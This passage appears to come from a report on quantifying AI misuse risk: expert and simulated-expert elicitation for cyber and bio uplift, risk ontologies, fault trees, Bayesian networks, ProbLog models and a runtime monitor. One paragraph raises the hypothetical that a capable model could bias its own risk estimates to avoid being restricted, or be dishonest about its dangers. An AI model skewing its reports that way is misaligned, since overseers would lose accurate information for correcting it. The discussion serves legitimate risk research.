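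| Fastest human team's time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest exercise, the five experts' answers average 58 per cent, but three said 70 or 75 and two said 38. Group A thought that a model able to do technical work would help criminals a great deal, because many lack the skill themselves. Group B replied that competition puzzles are tidier than real attacks and that using a model well is a rare skill. As Murray and colleagues point out, writing more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement, but a trial comparing attackers with and without AI might.

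The organisers had put people from the same organisation in different groups, so a shared employer doesn't explain the gap between the groups. Discussion may have widened it. One member of group B wrote that the conversation had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Even a good argument makes people's answers less independent when it spreads through a group. With so few people, the gap could also be due to chance.

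Some answers were inconsistent with the question. Two members of group A gave a lower figure for the two-hour exercise than for the 42-minute one, although a model that could solve the harder exercise was supposed to be able to solve the easier one. One of them thought the longer exercise was merely more tedious. Experts also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or every time. Murray and colleagues concluded that models available in early 2025 raised the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

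### Nine experts on one ransomware attack

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the pilot, followed it in December 2025 with a study that gave experts far more time. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered one risk model, in which fairly skilled criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The model had ten inputs, such as the number of attackers and their chance of getting past each defence, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability. Each expert would have had to make 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. To reduce the work, the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85 per cent of the time.

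The experts answered on their own, met online for a discussion, and answered again. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion. The experts' final answers differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than on probabilities. Disagreement about quantities was also greater for more capable AI, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same.

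This could simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But if one expert expects 100 attackers and another 1,000, their estimates of yearly damage differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else. The disagreement is greatest for highly capable AI, where a forecast would be most useful.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, since that distance is some reason for doubt. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore far from the group and no less sure of themselves. An outlier may be right, so this doesn't test accuracy, but the outliers can't all have been right. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the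 figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

### The yearly risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey on biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how this probability would change under various conditions.

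| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers to the questions about AI capabilities were similar. The figures are not entirely consistent, because a high score on a written test raises the estimated risk slightly more than the ability to make a virus does, even though that ability is much closer to the harm. Medians of separate questions needn't be consistent, and some experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of other abilities. Even so, "several times higher" seems to describe the judgement better than "fivefold", which suggests a measurement.

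Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts stood by their earlier answers, their estimate for 2028 should have risen towards 1.5 per cent.

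A later survey suggests that it didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though this survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The panel was different, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent, but an analyst who had kept using the 1.5 per cent estimate would have had a figure five times the new median. Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference.

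### Checking the experts against a trial

Parry and colleagues could test part of this panel's judgement because they asked its members to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a biology laboratory.

| | Novices who would finish, internet only | Novices who would finish, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
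| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27 per cent would have meant about 21 successful novices in the language-model group, but only four succeeded. Chance in the trial can't explain a miss of that size. The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, perhaps because specialists find it hard to imagine how badly beginners do. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

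Across the two surveys, respondents erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a virology test, and they overestimated how much AI would help a novice in the lab. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of overall risk, but nobody could have known that in advance.

The trial's results could also be used much like Cooke's questions with known answers. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had predicted those results most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18 per cent instead of 0.3. The middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, so choosing the better forecasters reduced the spread from 200-fold to about 70-fold.

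Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their answers on how future trials would affect the risk also became much more alike. But they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

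### Language models as experts

Human panels are too slow for large jobs. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for nine cyberattack scenarios, so it used people for the ransomware scenario and simulated experts for AI's effect in the others. Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. They took the model through the baseline figures, the benchmark task and the reasons for uncertainty before asking it for numbers. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

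Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by 6 per cent on average and by at most 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied in a risk model, and in some cases the increase in total risk from AI was more than ten times larger with the human estimates. Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts "more conservative", although underestimating risk is less cautious from a safety perspective.

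The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their uncertainty about total risk did not consistently grow as the AI became more capable. The humans' uncertainty grew steadily, which makes more sense because nobody has yet seen attackers use AI that capable. In some cases, the simulated experts expected a model to be less useful to attackers if it could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

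Ranges that are too narrow can distort an average even when the best guess is reasonable. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean as:

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

If the best guess for the number of attacks is 10, with limits of 5 and 100, the mean is about 24. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but sets the limits at 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. Something similar happened in two of the other scenarios, where the estimated damage fell when attackers gained the AI models of the time. Part of the fall came from the simulated experts' narrower and more symmetrical ranges, though they also thought those models might hinder a skilled attacker.

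We can't tell which kind of expert was right, because no one knows the true values. The trial in biology suggests that human experts can overestimate uplift by a wide margin, so the lower figures could be more accurate. Jackson and colleagues find the agreement between simulated and human experts promising, but note that researchers have not yet shown that the simulated estimates are accurate.

### AI systems that estimate their own danger

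Adding more simulated experts does little good if they all make the same mistakes. For *n* estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent estimates is:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If five personas of one model have errors correlated at 0.8, they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand such personas would provide as much as 1.25.

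Switching between developers' models may not help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares many models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The models' average estimate was 10.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. Models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than earlier ones. Much of this agreement probably comes from similar training data, since the models are unlikely to have evidence that the researchers lack. The typical estimate also rose with price, from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive, so choosing a cheaper model could nearly halve an analyst's estimate of the risk.

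Jackson and colleagues raise a further worry, which they call epistemic circularity: the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the source of the risk. Even without any bad intent, if developers train new models on published risk estimates, and older models produced many of those estimates, the new models will repeat them and appear to confirm them. A more capable model might also adjust its answers because they affect whether people restrict it or systems like it. Nobody has shown that this happened in SaferAI's study, and the low estimates there have more ordinary explanations. But the worry grows as models become more capable, and more capable models are also more attractive as forecasters.

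An analyst could score models on questions with known answers, as Cooke does with people, but a model may have seen the answers in training, so the questions would need to be about results that don't exist yet, such as those of the next laboratory trial. A good score would show that the model forecasts such trials well, but the model could still be dishonest about its own dangers. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when the two perform equally well, and recommend keeping people involved.

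### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think expert judgement cannot replace missing data in estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can count past car accidents, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. An astronomer can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but there is no comparable theory for advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events that have never happened. They add that governments should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, which is hard to do with a number that rests on someone's intuition.

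A good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, a forecaster who puts it at 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of 100, but her expected score is only about 0.0001 worse than if she had given the correct probability. She could still win the tournament while making errors of this size on rare events.

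Surveys on broad questions support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI researchers' estimates range from 0 to 70 per cent, which gives a government almost nothing to work with. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent and the median expert on biological risk at 1 per cent.

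Narrower questions do better only if someone can check the answers. The question about an epidemic in 2028 specifies a date and a death toll, but a year without one would fit an estimate of 0.005 per cent about as well as an estimate of 1 per cent. If the yearly risk were constant, it would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to rule out the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence. The questions about the laboratory trial had answers within months, which exposed large errors.

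Data can settle only part of a conditional question. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk of an outbreak would be if a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median answer was 0.7 per cent. A trial can establish whether the condition holds, but estimating the risk of an outbreak from that result still requires judgement.

Kaplan and Garrick defend using probability when data are scarce, and their argument applies here too, because a government that declines to name a probability still has to decide whether to require screening of DNA orders. Murray and colleagues add that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree, as the two groups in the pilot did.

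Stating a risk in numbers, rather than calling it "serious", also exposes the assumptions behind it. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. That chance rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI helps attackers plan and enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A critic who thinks 1.4 million is too high can substitute a lower figure and recalculate.

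These replies are a better reason to elicit numbers than to trust their absolute size. A comparison between estimates may still hold when the estimates themselves are badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, respondents estimated that safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk added by AI, and someone who thought every figure ten times too high could still accept that proportion. Absolute size would matter, though, if a regulator forbade any model that left the yearly risk of an epidemic above 0.1 per cent. Judging by the later panel, a quarter of respondents would put the risk at one-twentieth of that limit or less, and another quarter would put it at ten times the limit or more.

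## What makes a representation of risk computable?

A representation of risk is computable if it is written in a formal language from which a program can derive answers. Tests, incident records, trials and expert panels each supply a few of the numbers in a risk estimate. With a computable representation, a program can combine these numbers and redo the calculation whenever one of them changes, which a person would otherwise have to do. Many organisations have only a risk register, which lists risks in ordinary prose.

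An employer's risk register might contain this entry: "Poor-quality training data may lead to unfair outcomes for candidates. Likelihood: medium. Impact: high." A manager can read this quickly, but a program can do very little with it. If the contractor that labels the employer's training data reports making twice as many mistakes as it had thought, a program can't update the "medium" rating, because the register doesn't show which of the employer's forty AI systems learned from those labels. Another department may have listed the same problem as "label noise", which a search for "training data" will miss. A third entry might state that the screening system does not use past hiring decisions, although the labels came from those decisions, and no software will flag the contradiction.

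The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their risks, so this is a legal problem too. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, point out that this information has to be updated as the system, its setting and the Act itself change, and that the Act went through seven versions while they were developing their own scheme. Existing catalogues are large but hard to compute with. An MIT spreadsheet, for example, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, but it lacks the formal definitions a program would need to work out that one risk leads to another.

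### From a sentence to a calculation

The employer's entry becomes computable once it meets five requirements. The figures below, like all those for this employer, are invented.

| Requirement | Prose entry | Computable version |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | "Poor-quality training data" | Annotation error: the labels mark at least 5 per cent of qualified past applicants as unqualified |
| Explicit relations | "may lead to" | An annotation error raises the probability of poor training, which raises the probability of wrongful rejections |
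| Probabilities with sources | "Likelihood: medium" | 0.2 for an annotation error, from an audit of the contractor's earlier work |
| Units and time periods | "Impact: high" | At least ten qualified applicants wrongly rejected in one year |
| Rules of inference | None | Multiply probabilities along each path, then add the paths that exclude one another |

Each number in a representation of risk has to be recorded with its source, because an audited error rate and a committee's guess look the same once both are written as 0.2. Rules for using the numbers in calculations are just as important, because without them a program can display a probability but can't derive anything from it.

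Formal representations meet these requirements to different degrees. The scenario in the table, in which an annotation error causes poor training and the employer then rejects qualified applicants, can show what each representation adds.

### Categories and links

A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, so a user can look up every risk that comes from training data, but the results depend on how the taxonomy sorts them. If bad labels in training data lead a model to reject applicants, IBM's AI Risk Atlas would put that risk under training data, because it sorts risks by where they originate. One of MIT's two taxonomies sorts risks by their consequences and would put it under the harm to applicants. Neither category shows that the bad labels led to the rejections.

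An ontology adds defined relations, and a knowledge graph records facts using those relations. Golpayegani and colleagues built AIRO, an ontology of basic concepts for describing an AI system's use and risks, and VAIR, a vocabulary that supplies categories from the AI Act and international standards. They started from questions that users would need to answer, such as whether a system is high-risk under the Act and what information its registration requires. Both resources are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a World Wide Web Consortium community group maintains.

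With such a graph, the employer could record that the screening system has the purpose of ranking applicants, belongs to the field of recruitment, and was trained on label set 7. A program could then return every high-risk system trained on label set 7, which the employer needed when the contractor admitted fault. If the ontology also defines the Act's risk levels as mutually exclusive, the program can flag a system entered as both high-risk and minimal-risk. All of this depends on the relations between concepts. Golpayegani and colleagues note that another project, the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, has 444 concepts but no such relations, so a program couldn't use it to trace a rejection back to a label.

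IBM has tried to connect existing AI risk taxonomies. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes Risk Atlas Nexus, free software that holds several taxonomies in one knowledge graph and maps between their categories. A department that writes "label noise" could find what another department has filed under "annotation error". *GAF-Guard* (2025) connects AI agents to this software so that the agents can look up the risks relevant to a system from a description of its purpose.

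*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) comes from auditors whose own categories are now in Nexus. It ranks IBM's framework among the most serious published, but criticises its emphasis on faults that software can detect automatically. In the auditors' experience, many failures begin in governance and procedures. At the employer, for example, a recruiter might never read past the fiftieth résumé. A graph that omits the recruiter will return answers that look complete but leave out much of the problem.

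A knowledge graph can store the number 0.2 next to "annotation error", but it usually has no rule for turning that number into the probability of a wrongful rejection.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers solved this part of the problem long ago. A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to its causes through AND and OR gates. In the employer's case, qualified applicants lose out if the system ranks them too low AND nobody checks the low-ranked résumés. The system ranks them too low if the labels were wrong OR if the training data included too few people like them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2 for wrong labels, 0.05 for too few examples and 0.5 for no check, and that all three are independent:

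Ranked too low: 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24

Ranked too low and not checked: 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12

The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. The two here are wrong labels with no check, and too few examples with no check. Both include the missing check, so restoring the check would block either path.

An event tree runs forwards from one initial event. For example, an annotation error has a probability of 0.2. Recruiters check the low-ranked résumés and correct the error half the time, so the probability that it occurs and remains uncorrected is 0.1. If one appeal in ten then succeeds, the probability that the error leads to lasting wrongful rejections is 0.09. A fault tree is better for finding what could cause a known harm, and an event tree is better for finding what a known fault could lead to. A bow-tie diagram joins the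 two, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

Drawing a fault tree forces an analyst to specify how causes combine, which a sentence can leave ambiguous. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* sketches a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It lists convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR precise targeting of voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms, with no brackets. If the four are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the placement of the brackets changes the probability of the harm by a factor of about a hundred. The probability is about 20 per cent if targeting or amplification alone is enough, and 0.19 per cent if the campaign needs the fakes, the failure of oversight and at least one of the other two.

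### A Bayesian network by hand

In the fault tree above, wrong labels always spoil the ranking. Real causes do not always produce their effects, and a Bayesian network can represent this. It is a graph without cycles in which each node is an uncertain quantity whose probabilities depend on its parent nodes. In the employer's case, the arrows run from annotation error to poor training to wrongful rejections.

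Suppose poor training follows an annotation error 60 per cent of the time and occurs 10 per cent of the time without one. The probability of wrongful rejections is 50 per cent after poor training and 5 per cent otherwise. Each of the two causes can be present or absent, so there are four combinations.

| Annotation error | Poor training | Probability of this combination | Probability of wrongful rejections | Product |
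|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

The last column adds up to 0.14, the probability of wrongful rejections during the year. The same table can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the employer discovers wrongful rejections, the probability that the labels were faulty rises from 0.2 to 0.064 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.46. If an audit shows that the labels are sound, the probability of wrongful rejections falls from 0.14 to 0.095.

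That last figure is the benefit of cleaning the labels only if the arrows stand for causes. Careless employers might both buy bad labels and neglect to check the results. Cleaning the labels would then leave the employers just as careless, and the risk would fall by less than the network predicts.

Networks also become laborious to build as they grow. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and few experts would answer that many questions.

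### Rules for any number of systems

A probabilistic logic program keeps this arithmetic but states it as general rules. In ProbLog, a language of this kind, the employer's network takes five lines:

```
0.2::annotation_error(S) :- ai_system(S).
0.6::poor_training(S) :- annotation_error(S).
0.1::poor_training(S) :- ai_system(S), \+annotation_error(S).
0.5::wrongful_rejections(S) :- poor_training(S).
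0.05::wrongful_rejections(S) :- ai_system(S), \+poor_training(S).
```

The letter S stands for any AI system, ":-" means "if" and "\+" means "not". Given a list of the employer's systems, ProbLog applies the rules to each one. To answer a query, it adds up the probabilities of every combination of events in which the query is true, as in the table.

Rules can also describe how systems are connected. If two screening systems learned from separate sets of labels, the probability that both produce wrongful rejections is 0.14 × 0.14, or 2.0 per cent. If they share a set of labels, a single annotation error affects both, and the probability rises to 2.8 per cent. To model this, the analyst attaches the error to the label set instead of the system, and does not need to draw a new network for each pair. ProbLog treats uncertain events as independent unless a rule connects them, so an analyst who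 leaves out a rule is assuming independence.

### When a probability is a share of the news

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) used numbers from news reports in a ProbLog program in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*. Their example also runs from an annotation error through poor training to a rejected job applicant. They wanted users to be able to look up an AI system's risk level under the AI Act, see the hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures behind it, trace a hazard to its causes, and set thresholds for warnings.

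They took reports from the OECD's incident monitor and designed a step to remove duplicates. A language model small enough to run on a laptop picked out the relevant terms, using a vocabulary drawn from the AI Act and MIT's taxonomy. They tested three models on 100 hand-annotated reports and chose Gemma 3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations.

The paper gives its precision figures only in an online repository. With 100 reports, even a score of 90 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval from about 83 to 94 per cent. Mistakes also accumulate when the program links terms. If the language model had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each term right, it would get all five terms in a chain right only 59 per cent of the time. Humans review the output, which should catch some of these mistakes.

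For face recognition, the finished program returned these figures:

| Risk level under the AI Act | "Probability" | Smallest counts that would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 0.333 | 2 of 6 reports |
| High | 0.1667 | 1 of 6 |
| Limited | 0.1667 | 1 of 6 |
| Minimal | 0.333 | 2 of 6 |

The first figure, 0.333, is the probability that a report about face recognition, drawn at random from this collection, describes a use classed as unacceptable. It isn't the probability that a face recognition system will harm someone, because the collection, like other incident records, doesn't include the total number of uses. The figure also leaves out severity. "Unacceptable" is the Act's category for prohibited practices, so the figure describes the legal status of the uses that journalists wrote about.

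Fumagalli and colleagues describe the denominator in one passage as the number of times the same system has any risk level, but in another it seems to be the number of news reports in the whole collection. The four figures add up to one, which fits the first description. They could have come from six reports or any multiple of six. If there were only six, the 95 per cent interval for the share in the "unacceptable" category would run from 4 to 78 per cent.

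One example rule issues a warning when the share of reports that describe harm is at least 0.3. If two of six reports describe harm, adding a seventh about a harmless use would reduce the share from 2/6 to 2/7, or about 0.286. The warning would disappear although no system had become safer.

The formula for linking two terms has a more basic problem. Fumagalli and colleagues print it as:

P(Source | Target) = Count(Source, Target) ÷ Count(Source)

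The left-hand side is the probability of the source given the target, so the denominator should be the count of the target. Dividing by the count of the source gives the reverse, P(Target | Source). Suppose 10 reports mention an annotation error (the source), 50 mention a rejected applicant (the target) and 8 mention both. The right-hand side gives 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, the share of annotation-error reports that mention a rejected applicant. The share of rejection reports that mention an annotation error is 8 ÷ 50, or 0.16. This may be only a slip in the notation, but an employer who trusted the label would blame annotation errors for five times as many rejections as the reports support.

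Even with the right formula, multiplying such shares along a chain can give a misleading probability. Suppose half of the reports on rejected applicants mention poor training, and half of the reports on poor training mention an annotation error. The chain then gets a probability of 0.25, even if no report mentions all three.

The formalism works much better than the numbers in it. A user of the program can find every hazard involving a given system, trace it to its causes, change a threshold or replace the vocabulary, none of which is possible with a prose register. An employer could also replace the news shares with failure rates from audits of its own systems, and the same queries would then return probabilities of failure. Fumagalli and colleagues present the program as a demonstration of feasibility. They warn that a biased collection of news would undermine its results and suggest adding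 more reports and expert-written material. More reports would make the shares more precise, but the shares would still measure news coverage rather than the probability of failure.

Formal notation also makes some mistakes easy to find. One rule in the printed example uses the relation name "participatesIn", while the facts use "participates_in". ProbLog would treat these as two different relations, so anyone who ran the example would soon discover the problem. But running it would not reveal that "legal principles" is an odd choice for the exposure, which should be the job applicants.

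### Letting language models draw the graph

Fumagalli and colleagues chose the structure of their program themselves, as experts usually do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites an early example from 2017, in which Barrett and Baum drew fault trees of the ways a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, without assigning probabilities. Drawing such trees takes a long time, and a broad survey of AI risks might need hundreds of paths.

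Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, tried to automate the whole process during a weekend hackathon. A language model extracted chains of causes from a US commission's report on biological threats. One chain runs from voluntary screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, through weaker safeguards and an unscreened order, to avoidable deaths. A second language model proposed merging steps that seemed to mean the same thing and scored each proposed merger from 0 to 10. The program accepted mergers that scored at least 8, unless they would create a loop. The same model estimated the probability of each step and the damage from each outcome, and the program ran 1,000 simulations.

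The program ranks events by how much higher the expected harm is if they happen than if they don't. In the employer's network, the probability of wrongful rejections rises by 0.45 with poor training (0.5 − 0.05) and by 0.225 with an annotation error (0.32 − 0.095). Another ranking estimates the value of information, which is how much the expected harm would fall if a decision-maker learned a probability before choosing what to do. An audit has no value by this measure if the employer would clean its labels whatever the audit found. This second ranking is the more promising use of automation, because experts could use it to choose which few of several hundred estimates to spend time on.

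The rankings depend on the graph and the numbers, and both have clear faults. Each step has a single probability that applies if any of its causes has occurred, so three causes together make the step no more likely than one does. The program adds up the harm from all outcomes, so it could count the same people three times, under "first-wave excess mortality", "avoidable national fatalities" and "population-level avoidable deaths".

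Marx also says that he is not an expert on biological risk and could not judge whether the chains were correct, and that nobody can exactly repeat the run that produced them. The language models' safety filters refused some requests, so the graph may omit the scenarios that a risk analyst most needs. He advises against basing decisions on the results. The project is evidence that software can turn a document into a ranking in a weekend, but not that the ranking is right.

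### Inferring risk from behaviour

All of these models stay the same until somebody updates them. *CENTRY* proposes monitoring software that would continually revise its estimates while an AI system is in use. The software treats risk as a hidden state with three parts, one each for the system's data, hardware and model. It predicts what the system will do next, then measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual behaviour. It then infers which part is probably responsible and adjusts its own model.

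In a worked example with assumed inputs, a clinician asks an AI assistant about combining two medicines. The assistant confidently replies that no special review is needed, and cites no source. The monitor had given such answers a probability of 4 per cent, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5. The monitor rates the risk from data at 0.977, from hardware at 0.011 and from the model at 0.036. It then switches off a document source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

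The 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is greater than zero. Like the 0.333 for face recognition, it isn't a probability of harm, which here would mean a patient taking a dangerous combination of medicines. To convert the 0.977 into a probability of harm, an analyst would need to know how often high ratings precede real injuries.

A monitor that flags surprising behaviour can also flag harmless behaviour and miss dangerous behaviour that is familiar. If the employer's screening system has ranked qualified applicants too low since its first day, a monitor that learned from those rankings will treat them as normal. *CENTRY* allows for this by updating its ratings even when nothing surprising happens. But the monitor would have little basis for linking ordinary-looking rankings to bad labels without records of earlier cases in which somebody had established the cause.

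The support for *CENTRY* is mostly mathematical proofs that hold under stated conditions. One proof gives an upper limit on the probability that the true risk exceeds its budget. This limit is the sum of two probabilities: that the rating exceeds its own threshold, and that the true risk exceeds its budget while the rating is within its threshold. If the monitor keeps the first at 1 per cent but the second is 20 per cent, the limit is 21 per cent. Estimating the second probability requires independent knowledge of the true risk, which the monitor was supposed to provide.

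Another proof shows that the monitor can distinguish a fault in the data from a fault in the model if the two affect the system's behaviour differently enough. Bad labels and a badly designed model could both push the same applicants down the ranking, and watching the rankings for longer would not show which was responsible. *CENTRY* proposes sensible experiments, such as damaging one component to see whether the corresponding rating rises, but has no experimental results yet.

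### The arrows are assumptions too

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian networks partly because they let others inspect an analyst's assumptions. It also warns that the graph itself is a strong assumption and hard to validate. A paper by Fumagalli and colleagues illustrates both points. In its Bayesian network, annotation errors and poor training are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, but its later ProbLog example links annotation errors to poor training.

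If annotation errors (probability 0.2) and poor training (probability 0.7) are independent, the probability that both are present is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. If every annotation error leads to poor training, it is 0.2. A program can calculate either figure. These formal versions improve on the statement that "annotation errors and poor training can lead to discrimination" because they show that there is a choice between two assumptions. But choosing between them takes evidence from outside the program. An employer could, for example, train the same model once on the faulty labels and once on corrected ones, and compare the rankings.

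## How does a full model get from a test score to an estimate of harm?

SaferAI, the non-profit that ran the ransomware study with nine experts, has tried to carry out the whole calculation for AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion report, which includes the ransomware study, applies it to nine kinds of attack. The method uses an AI model's benchmark score to estimate a range for the damage expected in a year, in US dollars.

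The method has six steps. Analysts select scenarios, build a risk model for each, estimate the baseline risk, choose key risk indicators, estimate how the risk changes with those indicators, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a benchmark score, that analysts use to estimate something they can't measure directly. Monte Carlo simulation draws many random values for the uncertain inputs to find the distribution of the result.

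### Four factors

All nine risk models use the same formula:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Here is an invented example, in which criminal groups extort money from small companies.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 14% |
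| Attempts per group in a year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Probability of success | 4% | 7% | 1.75 | 43% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 | 7% |
| Yearly damage | $8 million | $29.6 million | 3.7 | 100% |

The increases in the four factors multiply, so the damage is 3.7 times as high even though no single factor doubles. An insurer who looked only at the cost of each claim would see a rise of 10 per cent.

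Murray and colleagues call the increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and the increase in the probability of success "efficacy uplift". Here, volume uplift is 1.92 (1.2 × 1.6) and efficacy uplift is 1.75. Defenders need more staff or better filtering to handle more attacks of the same quality, but better attacks may get past defences that used to work.

The last column uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors change. The rise in the probability of success adds $6 million to the baseline of $8 million if it comes first, but $12.7 million if it comes last. Shapley values average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the damage, which makes the calculation simple. The logarithm of 1.75 is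 0.56, which is 43 per cent of 1.31, the logarithm of 3.7.

### Choosing scenarios and dividing them into stages

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. It classifies attackers on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It takes targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and types of attack from a study of real incidents. These lists give about 560 combinations in the method paper's example. The analysts kept attacks that had been common, then dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

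The analysts also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. This is a sensible way to use scarce time, but if AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios, that is partly because they picked scenarios where they thought it would.

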